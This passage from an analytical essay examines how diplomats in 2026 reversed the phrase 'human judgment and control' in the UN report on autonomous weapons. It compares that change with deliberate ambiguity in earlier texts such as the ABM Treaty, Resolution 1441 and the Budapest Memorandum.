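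The African Group's statement of the previous day poses a similar problem. The group held that judgment precedes control, but its members Nigeria, Cameroon and Mali said nothing specific about the order in this debate. Their membership suggests that they preferred the old phrase but does not establish it, because Japan agreed with the group's statement and still supported the new phrase.

### What the transcripts can distort

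The United Nations makes these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and warns that they are not official records. In the Pakistani delegate's account of the African Group's statement, judgment "precedes and informs control", but in the Japanese delegate's account it "precedes and involves control". One of the verbs may be a transcription error or a slip of the tongue. "Informs" suggests that people judge first and then decide what control they need, whereas "involves" could suggest that judgment and control overlap.

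Other transcript errors affect the tally more directly. In the transcript, Belgium supports Ireland's proposal, "whereby human judgment and control are enforced". The delegate almost certainly said "inversed", since Belgium was explaining what it wanted in return for accepting the new word order. A coder who took "enforced" literally could miss that Belgium had accepted it. The transcript also says that Mexico accepts "controlled human judgement", presumably a mistake for "control and human judgment".

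Interpretation adds to the difficulty. Earlier in Mexico's statement, the English version has "judgment and human control", an order that nobody had proposed. The interpreter may have chosen it while following the Spanish, in which adjectives normally come after nouns. A statement interpreted from another language is therefore weak evidence about English word order.

A program that only searched for phrases would make further mistakes. Israel used the words "human judgment and control" when explaining its objection to them, so the program would count Israel as a user of the phrase. The acronym LAWS appears in the transcripts as "laws", "loss" and "flows". A careful reader can usually work out the meaning, and a language model might too, but a researcher would still have to check the model's codes against a sample coded by hand.

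### From words to motives

Even a perfect transcript would contain only what delegates chose to say in public. Norway and Mexico both referred to positions they had taken in informal consultations the week before, and the chair said he was considering another informal session the next evening on the paragraphs about the human role. Delegates may explain their real difficulties more frankly in such meetings, which the public transcripts do not cover.

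Public statements are also part of the bargaining. Belgium openly stated its conditions for accepting the reversal. Another delegation might keep its conditions private and object to the reversal to win concessions for accepting it. The tally would count that objection as a preference for the old phrase, although the delegation mainly wanted something else.

Comparing a state's statements over time offers somewhat better evidence of motive. Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey quotes the Czech Republic as saying that the final decision to end a life must remain under "meaningful human control". In September 2026, the Czech delegate denied that control and judgment form an independent standard. The two positions are compatible, since the first is about who should decide to kill and the second is about what the law already requires, but the emphasis has changed. To find out why, a researcher could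 date the change more closely, compare it with changes of government, weapons purchases and the draft texts under discussion, and interview the officials who wrote the statements.

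## Deliberate ambiguity in arms control texts

Supporters of "control" and supporters of "judgment" can accept the same sentence if each side can read it in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. *Still agreeing to disagree* (Byers, 2021) reports that lawyers generally trace the term to former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (Pehar, 2005) defines an ambiguity as wording that could have incompatible meanings when the context does not show which one applies. A rule that weapons "must remain under human control" is ambiguous in this sense if one government thinks it requires a radio link and another thinks it doesn't.

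Ambiguity can also be an accident. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considers accidents almost inevitable because delegates must settle complicated questions under severe time pressure. Ambiguity is deliberate when negotiators know that the words support both sides and leave them in anyway. When the ambiguity is accidental, a later interpreter can look for what the drafters all meant, but there is no common meaning to find when they knowingly disagreed.

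### Why negotiators leave words open

Byers explains that a state that is losing an argument may push for unclear wording to limit its loss. Two evenly matched sides may choose such wording to end a stalemate, since each can then claim victory at home, apply its own view and keep its position for later talks. One of his examples is the 1979 convention against hostage-taking. Three years earlier, Israel had sent commandos to Entebbe in Uganda to free hostages, and developing countries feared more interventions like it. The convention reaffirms the principles of the UN Charter but neither grants nor denies a right to use force in a rescue, so the delegates could agree on it without deciding whether the raid was lawful.

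His main case is Resolution 1441, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. In it, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". The United States and the United Kingdom argued that this breach revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. Opponents of the war replied that the resolution lacked the usual phrase for authorizing force, "all necessary means", and that the Council had to meet again if inspectors reported a failure to comply. But the resolution only required the Council to "consider" the situation at that meeting. The British government pointed out that some members had wanted the resolution to require a decision, but the Council had not agreed to this.

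Byers thinks the Council members knowingly accepted the ambiguity. France and Russia gained a delay and a chance that inspections would work. If war came anyway, the general rules on force would suffer less damage if the United States relied on a Council resolution instead of claiming a broad new right of pre-emptive self-defence. He therefore calls ambiguity a "legal safety valve".

Some of his evidence of intent is second-hand, from press reports that the French ambassador in Washington privately urged the Americans to drop their attempt at a second resolution, and that France advised them through other channels to rely on their own interpretation of the first. The text itself is stronger evidence, since experienced lawyers on both sides had eight weeks to close the gaps and did not. The ambiguity also had a downside, because states that feel an ambiguity has been used against them are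 wary of the next one, and Council members worded their next resolutions on Iraq much more tightly.

### Who decides what the words mean

Ambiguous words may favour the stronger party. Pehar quotes the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that ambiguities in the 1993 Oslo declaration made agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization possible, but that Israel was better placed to resolve them its own way. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* blames constructive ambiguity for prolonging the Oslo process and eventually causing it to fail. This seems to attribute too much to wording, since the conflict had many other causes. Pehar also denies that the strong always benefit, and some historians believe that Israel used an ambiguous resolution to mislead the more powerful United States.

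Pehar's own case is the Rambouillet talks of 1999 on Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. The Kosovo Albanians wanted a referendum on independence after three years, and the Serbs rejected any change without their consent. The mediators proposed a final settlement based partly on "the will of the people". American diplomats then privately assured the Albanians that the phrase meant a referendum. Under the draft, the foreign head of the mission carrying out its civilian provisions would also settle disputes over them. In Pehar's view this made things worse, because the Serbs expected him to side with the Albanians. The Serbs refused to sign, and NATO began bombing in March.

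Pehar suspects that American officials used the phrase to provoke a refusal. His evidence is circumstantial, and he accepts that the foreign mission may have been a bigger obstacle than the phrase. The case does show that a referee helps only if both sides trust them.

In *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, Pehar (2010) proposes that parties treat an ambiguity as the start of a dialogue about the beliefs behind each reading, and that they interpret each other's words charitably. This is good advice for governments that want the agreement to work, but it offers little protection against a government that doesn't.

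Ambiguity can mislead both sides at once. Suppose two states sign a treaty that requires "human control". Each would gain 10 points if a court later adopted its own reading and lose 14 if the court adopted the other's. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to gain

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 14 = 2.8 points,

so both sign. But they cannot both be right about their chances. If each really has a 50% chance, each should expect

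0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 14 = −2 points.

If no court will ever rule on what an ambiguous term means, each state can follow its own reading. This suits a state that mainly wants to keep its own weapons, but disadvantages one that wanted the treaty to restrain others.

### When ambiguity becomes expensive

Clarifying a phrase later may be harder than clarifying it at once. The 1994 water agreement between Israel and Jordan promised Jordan extra water without settling who would pay for it, and had no rule for droughts. When a severe drought came in 1999, Israel wanted to reduce its deliveries and Jordan protested.

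Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, studied how the two countries carried out this agreement. When politics and rainfall were unstable, they saw clarification as about much more than sharing water, which made it far more difficult. This difficulty did not rise steadily. Once a disagreement passed a threshold, it could quickly turn into a conflict, although there were early warning signs. Foday-Musa (2026), in *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, sees a similar danger in the Abidjan accord, a failed attempt to end Sierra Leone's civil war. He treats ambiguous provisions as a barrier to carrying out such agreements and an incentive for people who want to wreck them.

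Arms control may be more exposed to this problem than water agreements are. Two governments can calmly discuss whether "control" requires a radio link while the weapon is still being designed, but they will find it much harder after a drone without one has killed 50 people at a market.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against long-range missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under a separate text, Agreed Statement D, the two countries would discuss specific limits if either created future systems "based on other physical principles",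 such as lasers.

President Reagan announced research into a new missile defence in 1983, much of it on weapons in space. In 1985 his officials put forward what became known as the broad reading of the ABM Treaty. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that "ABM system" meant only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space, and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy it. On the narrow reading, the word "currently" meant that the treaty's list of components only described the technology of the day, so Article V covered lasers too. Agreed Statement D therefore applied only to fixed systems on land, which the treaty partly allowed.

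The ABM Treaty's drafters had reasons to treat future technology separately. Soviet negotiators were reluctant to limit devices that nobody could yet describe, and the American military wanted to continue research on land-based lasers. It is less clear that the drafters meant to leave the treaty ambiguous about space lasers. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, defended the narrow reading, under which the treaty banned developing and testing such weapons. If he was right, Reagan's lawyers found an ambiguity that the negotiators had not intended.

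The treaty's joint commission could consider questions of compliance but could not impose an answer on either government. The US Congress had more power because it controlled the money. Senator Sam Nunn studied what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972 and concluded in 1987 that the administration had presented the narrow reading. Congress then restricted funds for tests that went beyond that reading. The Reagan administration had already said it would keep its programme within the narrow reading as a matter of policy, and President Clinton formally returned to that reading in 1993.

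A dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia ended differently because the rule was clearer. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, and this one did neither. The Soviet government denied a violation for years, but it had no credible alternative reading of the rule and admitted the violation in 1989.

The United States left the treaty in 2002. By then it wanted a defence of its whole territory, which the treaty prohibited on either reading.

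### The undefined "nuclear explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. The hard cases are hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction briefly sustains itself but may release no more energy than a few kilograms of ordinary explosive.

The nuclear powers began the test-ban talks disagreeing about what to permit. The United States wanted to allow tests that released energy equal to about two kilograms of explosive, and some others wanted far higher limits. In August 1995 France and the United States backed a ban with no threshold, which diplomats call "zero yield", and the others eventually accepted it. American officials thought a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. Governments would have had to haggle over which experiments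 counted, some of them secret, and weapons laboratories would have known from a published limit how far they could go.

The common understanding that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits even very small nuclear explosions has lasted fairly well. None of the five recognised nuclear powers openly claims a right to conduct them. But the treaty doesn't define "nuclear explosion", which gave American opponents an argument against it, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard, and Russia denied it.

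Such accusations are hard to check. The treaty's worldwide network of sensors was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tonnes, which is

1,000,000 kg ÷ 2 kg = 500,000

times the energy of a two-kilogram experiment. The treaty also provides for inspections on the spot, but only after it enters into force, which it has never done. So the parties can agree on what the words mean and still be unable to establish whether somebody has broken them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if it depended on software that inspectors could not see.

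### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

Ukraine inherited many nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. It agreed to give them up, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave it security "assurances". Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but American officials avoided that word because they used it for promises to defend allies by force, as in NATO.

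The Ukrainian and Russian versions nevertheless use words that translate as "guarantees". According to American participants, the US delegation therefore had the other side confirm for the negotiating record that these words meant the same as the English "assurances".

A difference between languages served a similar purpose in 1967. The English text of Security Council Resolution 242 calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, which arguably lets it keep some of them. The French text refers to "the occupied territories". Byers cites a French jurist's account that some delegates would accept only the English text and others only the French, so agreement depended on the mismatch.

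Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum commits Russia to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force, so the choice between "assurances" and "guarantees" does not excuse these actions. The word mattered more for what the other signatories had to do. They had promised to consult, and to seek help from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but they had not promised to fight. Asking the Council for help was of little use because Russia has a veto there.

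The negotiating record protected Washington against the claim that it had promised military defence. But many Ukrainians still felt betrayed, because the public sees the wording of the agreement and not the record. Ukraine's leaders have since demanded guarantees with specific military commitments.

### When ambiguity holds

These cases suggest three conditions that might make ambiguity safer: a body that can decide what the text means, a shared record of the negotiations, and low stakes when states sign.

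| Text | Who could settle the reading | Shared record | Stakes at signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | A joint commission, only by agreement; Congress, for American tests | Disputed, but the Senate had its own | Low for space lasers, which did not exist | Narrow reading prevailed |
| Test ban | No court; inspections not in force | Fairly good on "zero yield" | High for weapons laboratories | Meaning held, compliance in doubt |
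| Budapest Memorandum | Nobody; Russia has a veto in the Security Council | Yes, according to American participants | High for Ukraine | Russia broke clear promises; Ukraine expected more help |
| Resolution 1441 | No court | Statements that supported both sides | Very high, with war close | Open dispute within months |
| Rambouillet draft | A foreign official whom the Serbs distrusted | No, and one side had private assurances | Very high | Serbs refused to sign |

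The five disputes suggest that none of the conditions is enough alone, but five famous cases cannot prove a rule, especially since ambiguities that caused no trouble are easy to overlook. Authority to decide what a text meant worked best when the body that held it could also enforce its decision, as Congress did by withholding money, although Congress could restrain only its own government.

A negotiating record has more legal weight when the text is unclear. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. As Byers explains, they may use the preparatory work to determine the meaning only if this first step leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. A record showing that the parties agreed on a meaning can then settle the matter, but one showing only that they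 disagreed confirms that the text is ambiguous.

Negotiators can more easily leave a question open when the stakes are low, but the stakes can rise later. Space lasers were a distant prospect in 1972 but had become a presidential project by 1983. Fischhendler's finding about unstable conditions suggests that what happens after an agreement is signed may matter more than how calm conditions were at the time.

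According to RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), the Moscow analyst Mikhail Troitskiy argues that ambiguity can do good if all sides knowingly accept it and consider how much of it their successors will tolerate. The Security Council's members probably met the first condition in 2002, but they did less well on the second, although the ambiguity was tested only four months later.

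### The ambiguity of "meaningful human control"

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the constructive ambiguity of "meaningful human control" may help to bridge the positions in Geneva. The phrase also lets governments discuss what people must do before they agree on what makes a weapon autonomous. But Amoroso and Tamburrini still want it defined. In their view, people must be able to catch mistakes that a weapon's own safeguards would miss, someone must remain accountable, and decisions about life and death must stay with moral agents.

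One proposal would require a high level of human control by default. States could accept less only for particular weapons and uses, through an international agreement reached by consensus. A ship's missile defence might qualify for an exception, and an anti-radar munition would need a separate one. Governments would then be arguing over a list of weapons instead of a general phrase, and could at least see what they were accepting. The weakness is that any party could veto an exception, so a government that relies on automatic defences would have to trust its rivals to approve them.

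The American law professor Rebecca Crootof accepted in 2016 that the imprecision of "meaningful human control" had helped it win support, but warned that governments' shared endorsement of the phrase may hide disagreement about what it requires. She also feared that some definitions could undermine existing law. For example, an army might defend an attack by saying that an operator had approved it, even though nobody had weighed the harm to civilians. She proposed treating the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as a minimum that the phrase can add to but never replace.

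The floor addresses the second danger well but does less about the first. Israel and Ireland could both accept it and still disagree over whether an army may launch a drone that nobody can recall.

An agreement on autonomous weapons would meet the three conditions only in part. The CCW has no court of its own to rule on what "control" means. Its public record is unusually full, but much of it consists of governments stating different interpretations, as Turkey did on the last day of the September 2026 session. The stakes are modest as long as the text is not binding. They would rise if the experts recommended a protocol in 2028, and armies are using and improving these weapons in the meantime. Bode and Watts's worry about air defences also applies, because if the words stay undefined, military practice may determine what they mean.

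Ambiguous wording can also favor one side in later negotiations. Byers cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in which one sentence lets members refuse patents on plants and the next requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. He expects the second sentence to carry more weight when members review the provision, because the whole agreement aims to strengthen intellectual property. By the same reasoning, later negotiators are likely to read the phrase that delegates settled on in 2026 more strictly if it appears among new obligations than among restatements of IHL.

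## The reversal of "human judgment and control" in 2026

The experts' report of September 2026 uses the phrase "control and human judgment", the last of several versions. In their draft nine months earlier, the wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Later versions first dropped "context-appropriate" and then reversed the order. UNODA lists both versions with the other drafts.

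| Date | Draft | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text | "human judgment and control" |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | "human judgment and control" |
| August 2026 | Chair's additional suggestions | "control and human judgment" |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | "control and human judgment" |

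Few delegations fought to keep the adjective "context-appropriate". In September 2025 they had held technical debates about what the whole phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). Both sides had reasons to drop the adjective. The United States had complained that it needed explaining, while Stop Killer Robots disliked any suggestion that the required level of control could vary. Cuba was unusual in asking for it to be restored. The next paragraph of the draft conveyed much of the same meaning by listing what people should take into account, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

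### The chair's package

In August the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested a new paragraph on the human role, which the experts debated on 1 September. Its first sentence reversed the order of "human judgment and control", stating that "control and human judgment" are needed for compliance with international law. Under the second sentence, human beings "exercise such control directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the weapon's use will comply with international humanitarian law.

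According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, he changed the order because some delegations found the wording unclear with "human" directly before "control". He meant the second sentence to balance the reversal and called the two a "package deal". He also left out an earlier assurance that the requirement did not imply constant direct human control. It was odd to take this assurance away from the states most worried about that reading, and Turkey asked for it back. The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes a similar point less plainly.

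The reversal put "control" before "judgment" and separated "human" from "control". Its supporters mainly wanted the separation. The United States said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", so plain "control" was closer to the group's past conclusions. The United Kingdom wanted room for controls other than human ones, such as technical limits on a weapon.

Egypt and Cuba objected to the order of the two terms, and Cuba's delegate said that control is not effective unless people have first judged what to do. Portugal objected to separating them, because "control" alone might mean control without a human in the loop. Pakistan objected to both the order and the separation.

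The chair's second sentence answered Portugal's objection fairly well by stating that human beings exercise the control, and Spain, Greece and Canada accepted the reversal on that basis. But the sentence did not address Egypt's complaint about which concept came first. A phrase such as "human judgment and measures of control" might have suited Egypt and the United States better, because it puts judgment first without calling control human. The British delegate proposed adding "measures of control" to the paragraph, but to explain the reversed phrase, not to replace it.

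### Ireland's price for the reversal

Ireland's counter-proposal accepted the new order, "control and human judgment", and restored the assurance about constant control that Turkey wanted. In return, Ireland asked for a stricter sentence saying that, however people exercise control, they "must retain the judgment necessary" to establish that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use. Under the sentence, they must also keep the capacity to give effect to that judgment "throughout the operation of the system".

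In return for the reversal, Ireland also wanted the measures that follow the paragraph to stay mandatory, the limit on the number of engagements to be restored, and the broad reference to international law to remain. Its delegate said that without stronger wording elsewhere, the reversal could permit weapons that do not allow the judgment and accountability IHL requires.

Most objections were to the last six words of the sentence, which Germany, Finland and Singapore thought might imply constant control. Germany preferred the rest to the chair's version and suggested ending the sentence at "give effect to that judgment", a cut Finland also wanted.

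The cut would have addressed Singapore's worry about air defence but removed Ireland's main point. Without those six words, the sentence does not specify when people must have the capacity to act. The commander who sends a drone into a valley at dawn has that capacity while she sets its limits. If the drone has no radio link, she loses that capacity at launch, but her army could claim that she had it when it mattered. Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from substituting for human judgment indefinitely.

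Norway had a better solution, which tied the capacity to the moments when the law calls for a judgment. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Norway added that people must be able to act on their judgment "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". An air defence crew with three seconds to react would seldom have to reassess anything, whereas the commander might have to several times in six hours. But Norway's version still referred to the operation of the system as a whole, so it kept the words that worried Germany and Finland. South Korea said it needed more time to understand the idea of "retention" and preferred to work on the chair's text.

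### The American package

The United States instead offered to explain why both control and human judgment are needed, provided that the text tied them to the rules on attacks and did not make them a legal standard. Under its proposal for the paragraph, people exercise judgment to determine what the rules require and carry out that judgment through direct or indirect control, which can include measures taken before use.

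The American delegation proposed matching changes to the surrounding paragraphs. They included a reference to "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", a good-faith standard for weighing the context, and a decision on whether the measures were options or always necessary. That afternoon the delegate supplied wording for most of the measures. He offered none for the measure that stopped a weapon from substantially changing its mission without human approval, and said that this measure remained a practical and legal problem.

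The package suggests that the United States objected to "human control" because the term might acquire legal status. The delegate was willing to say that people exercise control. His own text had human beings giving effect to their judgments through control, and he wanted weapons used within "a responsible chain of human command and control". A worry about new law therefore explains the American position on this phrase better than a wish for weapons without people in charge, although the delegate's resistance to the rule on mission changes may have had more to do with the weapons themselves.

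### Seven versions of one sentence

By the end of 1 September, delegates had at least seven ways of saying how people exercise control.

| Version | What people must judge | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Whether the use will comply with IHL, given the anticipated effects | Not stated |
| Ireland | Whether the effects will comply in the circumstances of use | People can act on their judgment throughout the operation |
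| Ireland's, with Germany's cut | The same | People can act on their judgment, at an unstated time |
| Norway | Whether the use complies, and again if circumstances change | People can act on each judgment during the operation |
| United States | What the rules on attacks require | People give effect to their judgment, if necessary by measures taken before use |
| Israel | Not stated | The use complies with IHL |
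| Russia | Not stated | People exercise control in accordance with IHL |

Russia defended its version with the unusual argument that IHL does not make a forecast of the consequences a binding part of human judgment. It also asked who would later decide whether a forecast had been correct. The question sounds like a worry about investigations or trials, though the delegate mentioned neither. That worry would be some evidence for the theory that governments choose words with their legal exposure in mind. The legal argument is weak because the proportionality rule already depends on the harm an attacker expects.

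France, looking for what the proposals had in common, picked out several promising ideas from the Irish text and an earlier British one, including that a commander must "give effect" to a judgment. The United States and the United Kingdom used the same phrase, and Egypt said that control gives effect to a judgment. These governments therefore largely agreed on how judgment and control relate, though they disagreed about which to name first. Pakistan pointed out that there was still no agreement on what "giving effect" requires.

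### From the open debate to the last evening

At the end of the day, In den Bosch told delegates that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he took them out of the open debate the next morning because everyone already knew everyone else's national position. The parties discussed them that evening in closed consultations. Governments' opening positions are therefore much better documented than their reasons for giving way.

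Wednesday's public debate still affected what the phrase could mean. Pakistan argued that the paragraph on the human role depended on a later one, which required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. People can anticipate a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and they can rely on that forecast only if the weapon consistently behaves that way. Investigators need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards who was accountable. Before Pakistan spoke, Russia had said that it still did not understand what these concepts meant or how states would apply them in practice. The United States had legal objections to several other paragraphs and warned that resolving these objections was essential to reaching consensus that week.

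The final report omits all four terms. Utrecht University's delegate, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, had already suggested how to do without them. The delegate said that banning weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already amounts to requiring predictability, and that the provisions on testing and bias cover much of reliability (United Nations, 2026, Wednesday afternoon transcript). The rest of the draft covered traceability least, so the delegate proposed that states keep operational logs.

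The chair circulated a revised draft on Thursday. On Friday afternoon he asked the parties to "stop the clock" and return at half past seven to finish the report. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day. This may be why In den Bosch dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), dates it to Saturday. AFP also reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text. That is the number of parties to the convention, and under the consensus rule it means that none of them objected, though some may not have taken part.

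### Who gained what

In den Bosch summarised the result for the parties the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the report requires control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. The transcription software produced "controlling human judgment", but he almost certainly said "control and human judgment", the phrase that Turkey and the United States also used for the text.

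The United States, Israel and the United Kingdom got the word order they wanted. In exchange, the text makes clear who exercises the control. France said the text reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy said that they do so directly or indirectly. This is the first half of the chair's August sentence, so Portugal and Spain kept the safeguard they had asked for. The United States praised the group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL.

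Ireland seems to have gained less. When the chair, France, Italy and the United States described the result, none of them mentioned a capacity to act throughout an operation. Their summaries were short, so this is only weak evidence that Ireland failed to get it.

The measures on human judgment and control appear not to have been worded as requirements. On Friday afternoon, a few hours before the adoption, Turkey gave paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples of where the draft used "must". The measures were by then in paragraph 36, having moved from paragraph 38 since Tuesday. Turkey's list was not exhaustive, but the absence of paragraph 36 fits the chair's plan to avoid such verbs there. The United States later referred to measures that "can support" compliance, which is how it had wanted states to understand them. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply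 human judgment and control.

Judging by statements from Turkey and France, the parties may have removed all or most of the rule on changes to a weapon's mission in the last few hours of the talks. Turkey was still explaining how it read the rule on Friday afternoon. The next week, France listed limits on a system's modification of its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. The United States, Israel and China had objected to the rule, while Italy and Germany had supported it. For a swarm that might add new targets to its own list, the loss of the rule matters more than the word order, because the rule would have required a person to approve the change.

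Accounts of the reference to international law differ. In den Bosch's summary uses the wording the United States had proposed, whereas Human Rights Watch says the final version narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone. The United States had proposed its wording to keep the text focused on the rules governing attacks, but Norway had said this wording would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. Both countries could therefore accept the wording without agreeing on which laws it covers.

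### Trading, and refusing to trade

Ireland, Belgium and Mexico all offered to accept the reversal in return for stronger wording elsewhere. This is a sensible tactic for a government that cares more about what armies must do than about what it is called. Germany came close to saying so when it called the content of the paragraphs more important than the word order. The risk is that the reversal goes through without the stronger wording, because a chair can reverse a phrase quickly, but a mandatory list of measures needs the agreement of every state that would rather keep them optional. Once several governments have said that they can live with the reversal, the other side also has less reason to offer anything in return.

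Spain weakened its own bargaining position most openly. Its delegate preferred the old phrase but said the priority was to consider whether Spain could live with the chair's proposals, because the perfect is the enemy of the good. This made an agreement more likely, but Spain also showed the other side that it would not block one. Egypt, by contrast, said it would be better to admit that more work was needed than to adopt an empty text, but it did not block the report. Either Egypt found the final wording good enough or its warning was partly a bargaining move, and its public statements do not settle which.

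Sweden, Belgium and Norway all argued that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise or a concession, since they had started from "meaningful human control". They were right, and the point was worth making, because a delegation that compares only today's two proposals will overlook what others gave up earlier. But this history does not show where a fair compromise lies. A government can make any position look like a concession by starting from a more ambitious one, and Israel could reply that it had objected to "human judgment and control" in earlier discussions and never agreed to it. The argument is most useful as a warning that a delegation can concede little more.

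### What Turkey put on the record

Turkey accepted the text but put its interpretation on the record. According to the United Nations transcript for Friday afternoon, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment do not establish new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She had prepared the statement for after the adoption but delivered it beforehand because there would be no opportunity later. On Tuesday, Turkey had asked for the text itself to state that constant direct control was not required. Its decision to read this into the record suggests that the draft did not make this clear enough.

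In the statement, Turkey also said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industrial activities or require states to share source code or training data. It added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey asked for the statement to be published on the convention's website, and the chair agreed.

A statement like this is easy to make and may be useful later, although it cannot change what the words mean for anyone else. If another government claims in 2028 that Turkey accepted a duty of human control, Turkey can point to a dated document to the contrary. The statement would also make it harder to argue that the parties had shared a stricter understanding.

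At the same meeting, the chair recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon, including what counts as a "specific group of targets". He invited comments, and the only delegation to speak said it would not discuss that paragraph. The chair's record is much stronger than Turkey's because he made it on behalf of the whole group and nobody objected. He recorded no similar understanding about control and human judgment at that meeting.

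### Is it constructive ambiguity?

Ukraine's delegate had raised this possibility on Tuesday, saying that control and judgment remained "not entirely defined", that leaving a term undefined can be "a deliberate strategy", and that states choosing it must be aware of the risks. But he warned that some actors could use the lack of a definition to act against the letter and spirit of IHL, and he wanted the text to keep criteria such as the anticipated effects of an attack.

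The delegates knew the wording was vague. They spent a full day explaining to each other how they read the phrase, and the chair deliberately wrote the measures to be neither mandatory nor optional. He also knew that vagueness can do harm, since on Wednesday he proposed clearer wording on weapons testing to avoid what he called "unconstructive ambiguity".

After this debate, a government could hardly claim that the phrase lets a weapon control itself with no person responsible, or that it requires someone to supervise every weapon continuously. The phrase remains ambiguous about whether people must be able to act on a new judgment after launch and whether the listed measures bind anyone. This is constructive ambiguity, because governments with incompatible answers to these two questions knowingly accepted the same text.

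Descriptions of the adopted text diverged at once. Three days after the adoption, Human Rights Watch wrote that the report affirms that "human control and judgment are required", which puts "human" back in front of "control". Turkey had already stated for the record that the same words create no new standard. Suppose the drone in the valley has no radio link and kills a family that arrived after launch. Human Rights Watch could argue that the commander lacked the control the report requires, and Turkey could answer that she had exercised that control at dawn, before the family arrived.
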